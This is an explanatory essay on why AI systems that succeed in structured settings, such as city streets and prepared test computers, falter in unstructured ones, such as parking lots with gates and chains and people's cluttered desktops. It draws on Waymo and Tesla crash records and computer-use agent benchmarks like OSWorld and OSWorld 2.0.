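# Why AI systems that master formal, high-stakes tasks can fail in informal, low-stakes ones

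## The claim, and the difference between stakes and structure

AI systems improve at different tasks at different rates, and some handle a demanding, heavily regulated task well but fail at one that looks minor beside it. Driverless cars are an example. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its service to riders in 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California completed 1,528,823 rides that month with nobody at the wheel and had 6.0 collisions per million miles over the third quarter, counting any contact, however minor. Yet in earlier years the company's cars had hit chains and gates, like those that close off parking lots, often enough that Waymo recalled the software in 2025.

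This contrast suggests a limited claim. Systems that have shown their ability in tidier settings can succeed much less often where much of what matters is unwritten, local or changing, even if they still succeed most of the time. This does not always happen. Waymo reports that a later software release made the gate collisions much rarer. Testing the claim also requires a comparison with a tidy version of the same task. If a system does just as badly there, the cause is a lack of skill rather than the setting.

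### Moravec's observation

Roboticists noticed a related pattern decades ago. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard and perhaps impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old child. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a sceptical essay, quotes his sentence in full.

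Moravec's paradox is a fairly specific claim. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, describes it as a contrast between formal reasoning on one side and perception and motor skills on the other. In Erdil's example, people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, which computers could do in the 1950s, but easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph, which software could not do as well as a person until the 2010s.

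Moravec's own field had given him good reason for the remark. Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that in the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs already performed about as well as college freshmen. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. When he wrote, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but robotics could still offer only an unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces on a real board. Moravec attributed this gap to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement and very little time to improve abstract thought.

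Moravec sorted tasks by the skill they require, whereas the claim about parking gates sorts them by setting and holds the skill as constant as possible. A car has to see and steer both at a signalled junction and in front of a chain hung across a driveway. Moravec's distinction classes both jobs as perception and movement, so it cannot explain why a car would manage one and not the other.

A program without a body can also fail because of its setting. One of Moravec's examples is a medical diagnosis program that may prescribe an antibiotic when a user presents it with a broken bicycle. The program contains no model of people, diseases or bicycles, so its results make sense only as long as users bring it the cases its designers expected. Moravec remarked in the same essay that reasoning programs worked from "small amounts of clear and correct information prepared by human beings". Some of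 the difference between the chess computer and the chess-playing robot may therefore have come from their settings. A camera's view of a wooden knight standing half off its square is less complete and more ambiguous than a move typed on a keyboard.

It is hard to separate the two explanations using robots, because skill and setting tend to change together. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, told a conference in December 2025 that robots do complex things well in controlled environments. He showed a video of a robot skipping down a sidewalk and pointed out that it was interacting only with the ground. Many robots at the time could do a backflip but had trouble with stairs or a glass of water. Picking up a glass takes a different skill from a backflip, because a person corrects the movement by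 eye throughout, and it usually happens in a less controlled place. Better evidence comes from cases where the same system does nearly the same job in two places, such as a car on the street and in a parking lot, or a program on a test computer and on someone's own.

### Structured and unstructured settings

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, offered a way to define "tidier". In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he objected that people defined an ill structured problem only as one that was not well structured, which explains little about either. He then listed characteristics, some or all of which a well structured problem has.

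The most important condition here is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. It must also be possible to represent the starting state, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider in between. From any given state, the solver must be able to tell which others it can reach directly. Simon added some stricter conditions. Anything the solver could learn about the problem must fit into the same representation. If the problem involves acting on the physical world, the representation must predict the effects of each action with complete accuracy. All of this must take a practical amount of computing.

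Tic-tac-toe passes easily. It has nine squares and two marks, the legal moves are obvious, and a child can check whether somebody has three in a row. Simon's contrasting example was an architect designing a house. There is no definite test for a good house. The client describes only some of what they want, and the architect may think of a material or layout that was not among the options at the start. Plans also don't predict the finished building very well. Simon observed that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though he presumably did not design them to.

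Simon was writing about problems, but the same idea applies to the settings where AI systems work. In a structured setting, the rules, permitted actions and test of success are written down and seldom change. In an unstructured setting, much of what matters (the rules, the goal, who goes first) is unwritten, local or changing.

These definitions do not draw a clean line, and Simon's paper aimed to show that there is "no real boundary" between the two kinds of problem. Structure comes in degrees, and how much of it a problem has depends partly on the power of whatever is trying to solve it. Simon described even chess, which looks like a model of good structure, as well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large". Choosing a single move is well structured because a program can search for the one that scores highest on some approximate measure of a good position. Over a whole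 game, the opponent keeps replying in ways the program did not foresee, so the program has to keep redefining its problem.

A robot in the real world faces a harder problem than a chess program. Its internal model leaves out most of the detail of its surroundings, and its predictions about the results of its actions are never exact, so it constantly encounters information it had not allowed for. For this reason, Simon refused to use the word "robot" for programs that acted only in simulated worlds. One example was Terry Winograd's well-known program, which moved toy blocks around inside a computer. The program had a complete and accurate description of its blocks, so Simon thought it avoided the difficulty that makes a real robot's work hard.

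By this standard, no car on a public road is in a structured setting, because pedestrians step out and trucks stop where they should not. A city street and a parking lot differ in degree. Traffic laws, painted lanes and signals determine much of who may do what on the street, and a parking lot has far fewer of them. The other pairs of settings cited as evidence also differ in degree, since a test computer may be somewhat untidy and a casual conversation follows some rules.

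Simon also thought that problems mostly arrive from the world without much structure, and acquire it "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". On that view, whoever prepared a well structured problem deserves part of the credit for a system's success at it, and we should expect systems to have trouble when nobody has prepared the problem. But he argued that a machine could deal with an ill structured problem by working on one small, well structured piece at a time and revising its picture of the problem as new information came in. He saw no reason to think that this would need a fundamentally new kind of mechanism. If he was right, better systems should gradually overcome a lack of structure, and failures from one year are weak evidence about what systems will do some years later.

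### Stakes

Stakes are how much harm or loss a failure brings. Everyday life has examples of every combination of high or low stakes with much or little structure. The two are easy to confuse because many activities that people regard as serious, such as flying an airliner or giving an anaesthetic, are both dangerous and full of written procedure.

| | Structured setting | Unstructured setting |
|---|---|---|
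| **High stakes** | A pharmacist fills a prescription | A parent minds a toddler beside a busy road |
| **Low stakes** | Two children play tic-tac-toe | A guest puts away the groceries in a friend's kitchen |

The pharmacist has a written order, labelled stock and a quantity to check, and a mistake could poison somebody. A mistake at tic-tac-toe does no harm, though the game's rules are if anything more complete than the pharmacist's. The guest in the kitchen has no list of what goes in which cupboard and may not find out that the onions are kept in the garage, but the worst likely result is that the friend spends a minute looking for them. The parent by the road has just as little written guidance, since no manual covers what a particular two-year-old will do next, but the worst result is a death.

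The comparisons that make AI look paradoxical usually set a grave, formal task that a system does well (top left of this table) against a trivial, informal one that it does badly (bottom right). Stakes and structure both differ between the two tasks, so the comparison alone cannot show which of them matters. The other two corners help separate them. Machines play tic-tac-toe well, so low stakes are not themselves the source of the trouble. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the game as an example of the countless tasks that are easy for both people and AI, and that researchers ignore because nobody finds them interesting. And if high stakes by themselves made a system perform well, a machine that could fill prescriptions should also be good at minding toddlers, which few people would believe without seeing it tried.

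This makes structure the more likely direct cause. Stakes may still matter a great deal indirectly, because people tend to write rules, pay for practice and assign supervisors where failure would have serious consequences. That would explain why the top left corner of the table has so many successful machines.

A setting counts as low-stakes here if its usual failures do little harm, even if a rare one could be very bad. Parking lots qualify because cars move slowly in them and the typical accident bends some metal. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists no injuries from the collisions with chains and gates, although the company accepted that such collisions could raise the risk of injury. But a car reversing in a parking lot could also hit a child. Similarly, an agent on a personal computer might typically save a file in the wrong folder, but on rare occasions it might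 send a private document to a stranger.

### Agents and how people test them

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as driving a car or operating a computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks or tasks whose scores a tester reports together or combines. A verifier is a program, rule or person that determines whether an attempt succeeded.

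A verifier links testing to structure because it provides, in practice, Simon's first characteristic of a well-structured problem. Chess has a verifier because its rules determine who has won, but legal argument has none. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that this may be one of the real limits on machine reasoning, because a program cannot write millions of legal arguments and learn immediately and accurately which of them were good.

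Benchmarks also depend on verifiers, because scoring requires some judgement of success. A test designer can score a chess puzzle or a piece of code easily and exactly. Scoring the guest in the kitchen would mean asking the friend, and a different friend might give a different answer. Structured tasks are therefore easier to put into a benchmark, and an agent can build up a long record of high scores before anybody has measured how it does in unstructured settings.

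## Parking lots: slow driving with few written rules

A robotaxi often drives on a street and through a seemingly easier parking lot in one trip, using the same sensors and software. In May 2019, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, described parking lots as a difficult environment for self-driving cars. His reasons, according to TransportXtra's *Parking lots are one of the most difficult environments for driverless cars* (2019), were that cars and pedestrians move unpredictably there and the ground often has no road markings.

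### What a car has to do in a lot

Suppose a robotaxi has to collect a passenger from the door of a supermarket. When it leaves the street, it has to find the lanes. Streets have painted lines and kerbs, but in many parking lots the paint marks only the stalls, and the lane is the space between two rows of them. An arrow may show the lane's direction, or the software may have to work it out from the angle of the stalls. Some of the pavement, such as the strip behind a row of shops, is meant for delivery trucks.

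The car also has to work out who goes first. At most street junctions, signals, signs and traffic law settle this. A parking lot may have no stop sign where drivers need one, and drivers disregard many of the signs and markings it does have. In Robohub's *Robocar parking* (2015), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, wrote that drivers ignore the arrows, stop in the aisle to wait for somebody to leave, and follow a departing shopper at walking pace to claim the space. People handle some of this with gestures. Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos* describes a person who gets into a parked car and waves at a waiting driver. The wave may mean that the person is about to leave or that they are staying.

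Lot owners also put up their own signs, written for people. *Robocar Parking*, Templeton's longer version of the same article, gives examples. Owners reserve spaces for electric cars, expectant mothers, the employee of the month or the customers of one shop. They make some aisles one-way in nonstandard ways and put up gates that open only for a ticket or a payment. A driver new to the lot can read these signs and usually guess what the owner wants, but knowing the standard road signs gives software little help in interpreting them.

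Cars back out of stalls while people walk between them. A shopper with a large box may cut across the aisle, and a child may step out from behind a minivan. Low speed helps a great deal. Templeton points out that a car at parking-lot speed can stop very quickly, and that nobody minds if it slows further near a vehicle that blocks its view.

Finally, the car has to judge whether a gate or chain is closed. Few streets end in a barrier, but many lots have one at the entrance, and it opens and closes with the time of day or with each paying customer. A chain is thin and sags in the middle. The car will hit it unless the software detects it, recognizes it as an obstacle, and stops or turns the car back in time.

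### Collisions with gates, chains and bollards

Waymo did not say which of these mistakes its cars had made. In its May 2025 recall filing, the company blamed only the way its software detected the barriers or responded after detecting them. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles.

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, had opened an investigation a year earlier, on 13 May 2024. Ten days later it asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. CBS News gave the same total of 16 in *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*. Nobody was hurt in the collisions.

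Waymo said it had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on software updates when the investigation began. It released the final version on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on every car by 26 December, so the recall the following spring covered software that no car was still running. The filing contains no before-and-after rates to show how much the new version reduced such collisions. The collision on 11 December happened while Waymo was still installing the update, so it could have involved either version.

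Sixteen collisions in two years is a small number. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel from 2021 to 2024. If all 16 collisions happened during those miles, the cars hit a gate or chain about once every three million miles. Miles are a poor measure of how often the cars could have hit one, though, because a car may drive for days without meeting a closed chain. The filing does not give the number of barriers the cars met and avoided.

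Collisions with other stationary objects are a better comparison. Teoh and colleagues sorted the public-road crashes that all US operators of driverless cars reported over the same four years. They found nine collisions with fixed objects, not counting parked cars, even though companies then had to report the slightest contact. Waymo alone hit gates and chains more often than the whole industry hit poles, walls and similar objects on public roads. The two counts may overlap, and Waymo did not say how many of its 16 barriers stood at parking lots rather than across driveways or private streets. Still, the cars were already good at avoiding stationary objects, and barriers that open and close were an exception.

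Tesla's cars had similar trouble. A feature called Actually Smart Summon lets an owner use a phone to make the car drive itself a short distance, for example from its parking space to a shop door. The owner has to supervise it throughout. NHTSA opened an investigation of the feature in January 2025 and closed it on 3 April 2026. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. Nobody was hurt, and no car hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

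The agency said incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions. If "millions" means at least two million, that is fewer than one known incident in 12,000 sessions. The true rate is probably higher, because the agency worked from complaints and some owners would not have complained about a scratch.

The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically soon after setting off. In two cases, snow covered some or all of the car's forward-facing cameras, the software did not detect the blockage, and the car drove into an empty parked car. In another case, a car failed to stop for a gate arm at a garage exit.

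In all three of those cases, the person with the phone could have stopped the car and did not, and in the two snow crashes the app was showing the obstructed camera view. But the app did not always show everything around the car, so some users could not tell that a collision was coming. The record is hard to use as a measure of the software because it leaves out mistakes that attentive owners caught in time and includes crashes that more attentive owners would have prevented.

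Tesla responded with six software updates. Four, all in January 2025, improved the detection of blocked cameras. One in February improved the car's response to moving gates by estimating more accurately which parts of the space around the car were occupied. The last, in November 2025, added detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor. It noted that closing the case was not a finding that the feature had no safety defect.

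### Which part is hard

Not every parking lot is hard for a driverless car. Templeton's article called a simple, uncrowded lot "a pretty easy problem". In 2009 a research car called Junior 3 entered a lot, searched for a space and parked in it. The early demonstrations needed lots with no pedestrians and no other moving cars, but by 2015 Templeton thought that reasonably well-behaved traffic should no longer be a big problem. A driverless car could also use the empty rows at the back, since nobody has to walk from there.

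He thought the hard part was crowded lots, where people compete for spaces under unwritten rules. As far as he knew in 2015, nobody had tried to solve that problem. He did not think it was one of the great unsolved challenges of AI, and guessed that it was much easier than winning at *Jeopardy!*, because parking lots have principles that people pick up with practice. Cars could often avoid the problem by going to another lot nearby or having the passenger park. A robotaxi has even less need to compete for a space, because after dropping off one passenger it leaves to fetch the next.

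The records from Waymo and Tesla point to a different difficulty, because gates, chains, bollards and parked cars do not compete for anything. But this is weak evidence against Templeton. An agency that looks for safety defects has little reason to record a failed negotiation, such as two cars blocking an aisle while each waits for the other to go. Crash records will therefore overstate how much of the trouble comes from physical objects rather than unwritten conventions.

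Research tests don't fill this gap, because most of them cover only the parking manoeuvre. In *ParkFormer* (2025), a system for parking a car in a simulator, each attempt starts within seven metres of a preselected empty space. The cars in the other spaces never move, although pedestrians walk around at random. *ParkingScenes* (2026) provides 704 simulated parking runs, covering 16 scenarios for reversing into a space and six for parallel parking, each with and without pedestrians. Models trained on these runs parked better than models trained on manually recorded runs without the same structure. Neither project tests whether a system can find a space, read the signs or deal with a driver who wants the same space.

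Data on how cars and pedestrians interact in parking lots are scarce. *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026) attributes this to the design of earlier datasets, most of which did not focus on unstructured places or encounters between cars and pedestrians. One of the few exceptions is the Dragon Lake Parking dataset of 2022, which researchers recorded with drones above a parking lot in China. Because such data are scarce, a system could score very well on published parking tests without anyone knowing how well it drives in a busy lot.

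### How Waymo prepared its cars

Waymo dealt with the lack of structure in parking lots partly by practising and partly by supplying structure itself. It practised on 91 acres of the former Castle Air Force base near Merced, California, where its staff laid out several kinds of mock parking lots. Stephanie Villegas, who led this work, told Popular Science that lots have no standard rules for how people move about and are "just kind of lawless". Her team could control how many cars reversed out of stalls, whether pedestrians kept to the proper places, and whether they carried large objects that changed how they looked to the sensors. As the scenes became more complex, the car had to predict more things at once.

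Waymo's cars improved because engineers watched what went wrong and changed the software, not through exposure alone. For example, dumpsters often stand inside walled enclosures with swinging doors. Lasers and cameras can't see through the concrete, and a shopping cart or a person can come out from behind it, so the cars learned to pass these enclosures slowly.

The company supplied structure by mapping each lot in advance, the kind of preparation Simon had in mind. Its cars drove through the lot and recorded the layout with lasers, cameras and radar. Staff then removed anything that would not be in the same place next time, such as pedestrians, and labelled the rest. The finished map showed where the car could drive, which way the stalls faced and which areas were off limits. It included a second route in case a truck blocked the first. If a lot lacked a stop sign where there should have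 been one, the map could include an "implied stop", and the car would halt there.

A chain that a shopkeeper hangs across the entrance at closing time is hard to map, since only its posts are permanent. That may help explain why gates and chains remained a weak point after so much preparation, though Waymo did not give this as a reason.

Mapping parking lots also costs money, and Templeton noted that any one driver will never park in 95% of a city's lots, whereas everyone uses its main roads. He suggested that lot owners could do some of this work by entering their own special rules, since they would benefit from attracting driverless cars. Nobody would be hurt if an owner forgot a rule such as one reserving a space for the chief executive.

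By 2026, parking lots were an ordinary part of Waymo's service. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2023), a paper by Waymo staff, already listed them among the places where the driverless cars operated, with no restrictions on manoeuvres. When a car meets something uncommon or hard to interpret, it can contact a human agent, who gives it more information about its surroundings. Waymo counts this remote assistance among the reasons it could expand safely. Human agents may therefore account for some of the cars' success in parking lots.

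New situations kept turning up as the service grew, The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Gates also continued to cause some difficulty. *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in The Machine Record, an online incident registry, describes how a car got stranded on a rail crossing in November 2026 and reversed through the lowered gate arm to get clear. Breaking the arm was surely better than staying on the tracks, so a rule against ever touching a gate would have been wrong in this case.

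### Human drivers and the missing crash rate

People hit things in parking lots too, so a robotaxi that clips a bollard might still be doing better than the average human driver. Comparing them requires a human crash rate for parking lots, which the usual sources do not provide.

Kusano and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of US crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. In their figures for San Francisco, police records show 5.86 crashes per million miles for human drivers. A study of cars that carried recording equipment, most of them used for ride-hailing, found 64.9, about eleven times as many. That study covered city streets in general and had no separate figure for parking lots, but many parking-lot scrapes are the kind of minor contact that police records miss.

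Even when someone reports a parking-lot crash, it is often missing from the figures. Teoh and colleagues explain that police data typically leave out crashes on private property, such as parking lots, garages and driveways. To keep their comparison fair, they removed robotaxi crashes in such places as well. Of 977 incidents that companies reported from 2021 to 2024, 88 did not happen on a public road. They also removed 76 events that they did not regard as crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. After these and other exclusions, they found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police.

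That result is good evidence about streets but doesn't cover parking lots. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, also excluded lots from a study of all the companies that report automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA. Of 3,253 reports up to August 2026 in which the automated system was driving, Jang set aside 222, or about 7%, because the crash happened in a parking lot. This share doesn't show whether lots are more or less dangerous for the cars than streets, since that also depends on how many miles they drove in lots. The share is also probably too low, because the federal rule requires reports only for crashes on public roads.

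Waymo's own comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 and showed 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its human benchmark is also for surface streets. Waymo excludes crashes in which its car was parked in a valid space, but it does not list moving cars in lots among its exclusions. If its reported injury crashes in lots are counted, the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo, because the human benchmark leaves such crashes out.

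The exclusion probably makes little difference to the overall verdict on safety. Teoh and colleagues removed 88 incidents, equal to about 12% of the 736 they kept. Adding the same proportion to Waymo's more serious crashes would raise their rate from 1.28 to about 1.43 per million miles. That would still be about 65% below the human rate of 4.06, which includes no parking-lot crashes.

The exclusion matters much more for whether the cars lose some of their advantage when they leave the street. The published comparisons would look the same whether the cars were far better than people on roads and worse in lots, or better in both by different margins. The nearest substitute for parking-lot data is crashes that happen while a car is reversing on a public road. Teoh and colleagues found only one such crash among Waymo's more serious ones, which put Waymo's rate at 0.38 times the human rate, but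 with so few cases the true figure could lie anywhere between 0.05 and 2.69 times.

A proper test would compare robotaxis with human-driven cars that record every contact, in the same lots, and measure contacts per visit rather than per mile. Public reporting rules have instead become looser. IIHS researchers had wanted the rules for robotaxis to resemble those for human drivers, because sorting through hundreds of trivial incidents was slow, and in June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage. IIHS notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies are still more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies. But a scratch from nudging a bollard may no longer be reported, so the official count of such contacts could fall even if robotaxis hit just as many bollards.

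## Cluttered computers: from prepared test machines to people's own desktops

Computers allow a fairer comparison than parking lots, because a tester can copy a machine exactly, change one thing and give an agent the same job again. Researchers have published few such paired tests, though. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one set of tasks with a different, messier set, so it is often unclear what made the agents fail.

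A computer-use agent works in a loop. The software around the AI model, called the harness, takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. The harness carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. This continues until the model marks the task as finished, gives up or runs out of steps.

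Newer agents do more at each step. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes agents that write a short program at each step instead of choosing a single click. The program can click, run commands, check the result and repeat, and the model requests a new screenshot only when it needs one.

### How OSWorld prepares and scores a task

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, a benchmark published in 2024, contains 369 tasks in everyday software. Before the agent starts, the task's configuration file sets up a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the right files in place and the right programs open. After the agent stops, the task's scoring script retrieves the files or settings that should have changed and checks them. Each task therefore has a known starting state and a definite test of success, two of Simon's marks of a well structured problem.

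Testers sometimes drop a task to keep that structure. Eight of the tasks use Google Drive, and their set-up can fail when a network address changes, so XLANG Lab allows testers to leave them out.

In 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, and the best model completed about 12%. The models failed mostly because they clicked in the wrong place or did not know how the software worked. In July 2025, XLANG Lab repaired faulty tasks and reissued the benchmark as OSWorld-Verified.

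Agents passed the human score in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which LLM Stats lists at 72.7%, may have passed it first. By August the top agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2%. The comparison with people is slightly inexact because the human score predates the repairs to the benchmark.

### OSWorld 2.0

Those scores are weak evidence of how well AI systems handle longer jobs, because the median task in the original benchmark takes a person about two minutes and few tasks involve more than one or two programs. In June 2026 XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a harder successor, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The median of its 108 tasks takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

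The new tasks also have messier surroundings. The designers built 31 imitation websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, and filled them with a fictional user's messages and records. In some tasks, a new message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it should do. In others, a fact the agent needs isn't on the computer, so it has to ask a simulated user, played by another AI model.

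In one task, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find the receipts in an email account, match them to charges in a bank account and get the user's employee details from an earlier claim. An email that arrives partway through changes the claim, and the records contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

A task has 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. At release, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%.

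The designers read through the agents' runs and concluded that the agents failed mainly because they lost track of the task, rather than because of problems with clicking or coding. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading something else, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted vendors again, but agents kept following the old rules. In a visa task, the weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing financial documents. Agents also seldom checked their work, and no model spent as much as 7% of its activity recovering from or repairing mistakes.

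There is less evidence on guessing than on the rest, because only six tasks require the agent to ask the user a question. On those six, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0%, slightly above its average of about 49% for the whole benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 43.1%, compared with 49.5% overall. Agents did guess when they should have asked, but these tasks were not clearly harder for them than the others.

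Scores have since risen quickly. In December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a data company that worked on the benchmark, with 44.33% full completion and a partial score of 77.67%. The leaderboard also lists a run of the same model with the same settings at only 31.43%. It includes no explanation for the gap and no results for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

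Results from other testers are hard to compare with these. Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores, warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in their tasks and grading. Some companies also report results only on the 82 tasks that do not need the internet. On that subset, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra fully completed 46.3% of the tasks when it could write programs and 36.6% when it could use only the mouse and keyboard. The best agents therefore complete somewhat under half of the tasks, about twice the share at release. However, the subset is tidier than the full benchmark because it leaves out websites that might change.

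The new benchmark's tasks are far longer as well as messier, so mess alone doesn't explain the drop from 90% on the old benchmark to under 50% on the new one. An agent with 27 checkpoints to pass has more chances to miss one, and length clearly matters. At release, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any of the tasks that take more than 163 minutes.

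Length does not fully explain the failures, though. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, meaning that their average partial score was above 70%. On 44%, the average was below 30%. Some of these short tasks involved moving targets, such as a booking task in which a pop-up window drifts across the screen, so its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Others required the agent to check an edited picture or video by eye. The group is small, since about 70% of all the tasks take a person more than an hour, and these difficulties are partly a matter of skill. The benchmark results cannot establish how much of the failure comes from length and how much from mess.

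OSWorld 2.0 is also still a prepared setting in one important respect, because every task has an answer written in advance. The designers accepted a task only after two people had completed it, and they removed any task that remained ambiguous.

### The same tasks with disturbances added

Running the same tasks with and without disturbances avoids the problem of length. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of disturbance to the original OSWorld tasks, one at a time, which gave 3,321 disturbed tasks. The disturbances all happen in ordinary use, and none is an attack. The best existing agent tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.21% of the undisturbed tasks. The table shows its results under each disturbance.

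| Disturbance | What happens | Tasks completed | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups | A window suddenly appears on the desktop | 10.28% | 13.93 |
| Verification | The computer demands a login | 10.48% | 13.73 |
| Resolution change | The screen switches to a different resolution | 11.69% | 12.52 |
| Multiple apps | Windows from other programs overlap | 19.25% | 4.96 |
| Minimized app | The program in use disappears from view | 20.84% | 3.37 |
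| Network error | The internet connection drops | 22.02% | 2.19 |
| Accidental touch | A stray click opens a menu or presses a button | 22.54% | 1.67 |
| Subtitles | Text from a music or video program covers part of the screen | 22.75% | 1.46 |
| Marks | Shapes from an animation, such as a screensaver, appear on the screen | 23.31% | 0.90 |

The average loss was about six points, or a quarter of the agent's original score. Pop-ups, login demands and resolution changes caused nearly three quarters of the total loss, and the agent coped fairly well with the rest. It often clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was clearly visible. After a stray click opened a menu, it tended to focus on the menu instead of returning to its task.

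The login result partly reflects how the task was scored. The agent did not have the password, so it could not have logged in, however skilled it was. But it kept trying actions that could not work when it should have reported the problem.

Sun and colleagues then trained an agent on 128 tasks from their benchmark and added a second model that watched for changes in the environment. Together these changes raised the success rate from 10.28% to 21.51% with pop-ups and from 10.48% to 20.15% with login demands. The second model also checked the machine before the task began and requested a new setup if it found a fault. This is sensible in a test, but it restores the prepared setting, and people cannot reset their own laptops to a clean state whenever a login expires.

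This is the clearest evidence that surroundings alone can make an agent fail, because each disturbed task has an undisturbed version to compare it with. But the agents were weak. They had only ten steps per task, and even the best failed three quarters of the undisturbed tasks. The experiment does not show how much a pop-up would lower the success rate of an agent that completes 90% of OSWorld-Verified.

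### Tasks that users chose

Another way to make a test less tidy is to let users set the tasks. For *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a website where a user sets up a cloud computer and writes a request. The user can open particular websites or upload files to make the computer more like their own. Two anonymous agents then attempt the request on identical copies of that computer. The user watches recordings of both attempts, marks whether each succeeded and votes for the better one.

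The researchers kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 users and used them to rank 12 agents. Claude Sonnet 4 came first, as it had on OSWorld among the agents on both lists, but the order below it changed. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent built for computer use, ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld but below it on the users' tasks.

That reversal was modest. Users judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 52.3% of its tasks and UI-TARS-1.5 49.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led by 48 points on the ranking's scale, which works like the ratings used in chess. If a lead is *d* points, the model predicts that users will prefer the higher-ranked agent with probability

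1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

For a lead of 48 points, that is about 57%, so users would often have preferred UI-TARS-1.5.

The ranking may have changed because the tasks were different or because users were now the judges, since a vote can reflect how pleasantly an agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's and ranked the agents separately on each group. UI-TARS-1.5 did better relative to the others on the tasks that resembled OSWorld, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet still ranked first. Users judged both groups in the same way, so the mix of tasks explains at least part of the change. One plausible reason is that developers had tuned some agents to the kinds of tasks in OSWorld.

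This study is better evidence about unfamiliar requests than about clutter, because it used fresh cloud computers, though users could add files to them. Most of the users (821 of 1,058) were paid participants who had to think of a task and may not have needed it done. The agents are also out of date. Like OSWorld 2.0, the study found in its analysis of errors that agents asked users for clarification too rarely.

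### How a person's own computer differs

No benchmark described so far runs on a computer that someone already uses. Zhou and colleagues built a harness for such computers and list five ways these differ from test machines.

On a test machine, the agent has the mouse and keyboard to itself. On a person's own computer, the owner may keep working while the agent runs, so the agent cannot assume that it controls the pointer or that its own last action caused a change on the screen. As in a parking lot, no signal settles who goes first. The researchers' harness tries to operate windows in the background and asks the owner before taking over the mouse.

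The screen also changes for reasons unrelated to the task. Windows open, close, move and cover one another while the model is deciding what to do, so a button may have moved by the time the model clicks.

A benchmark usually gives one instruction at the start, but an owner may also correct the agent or add a condition halfway through. The agent then has to revise its plan without losing the work it has already done.

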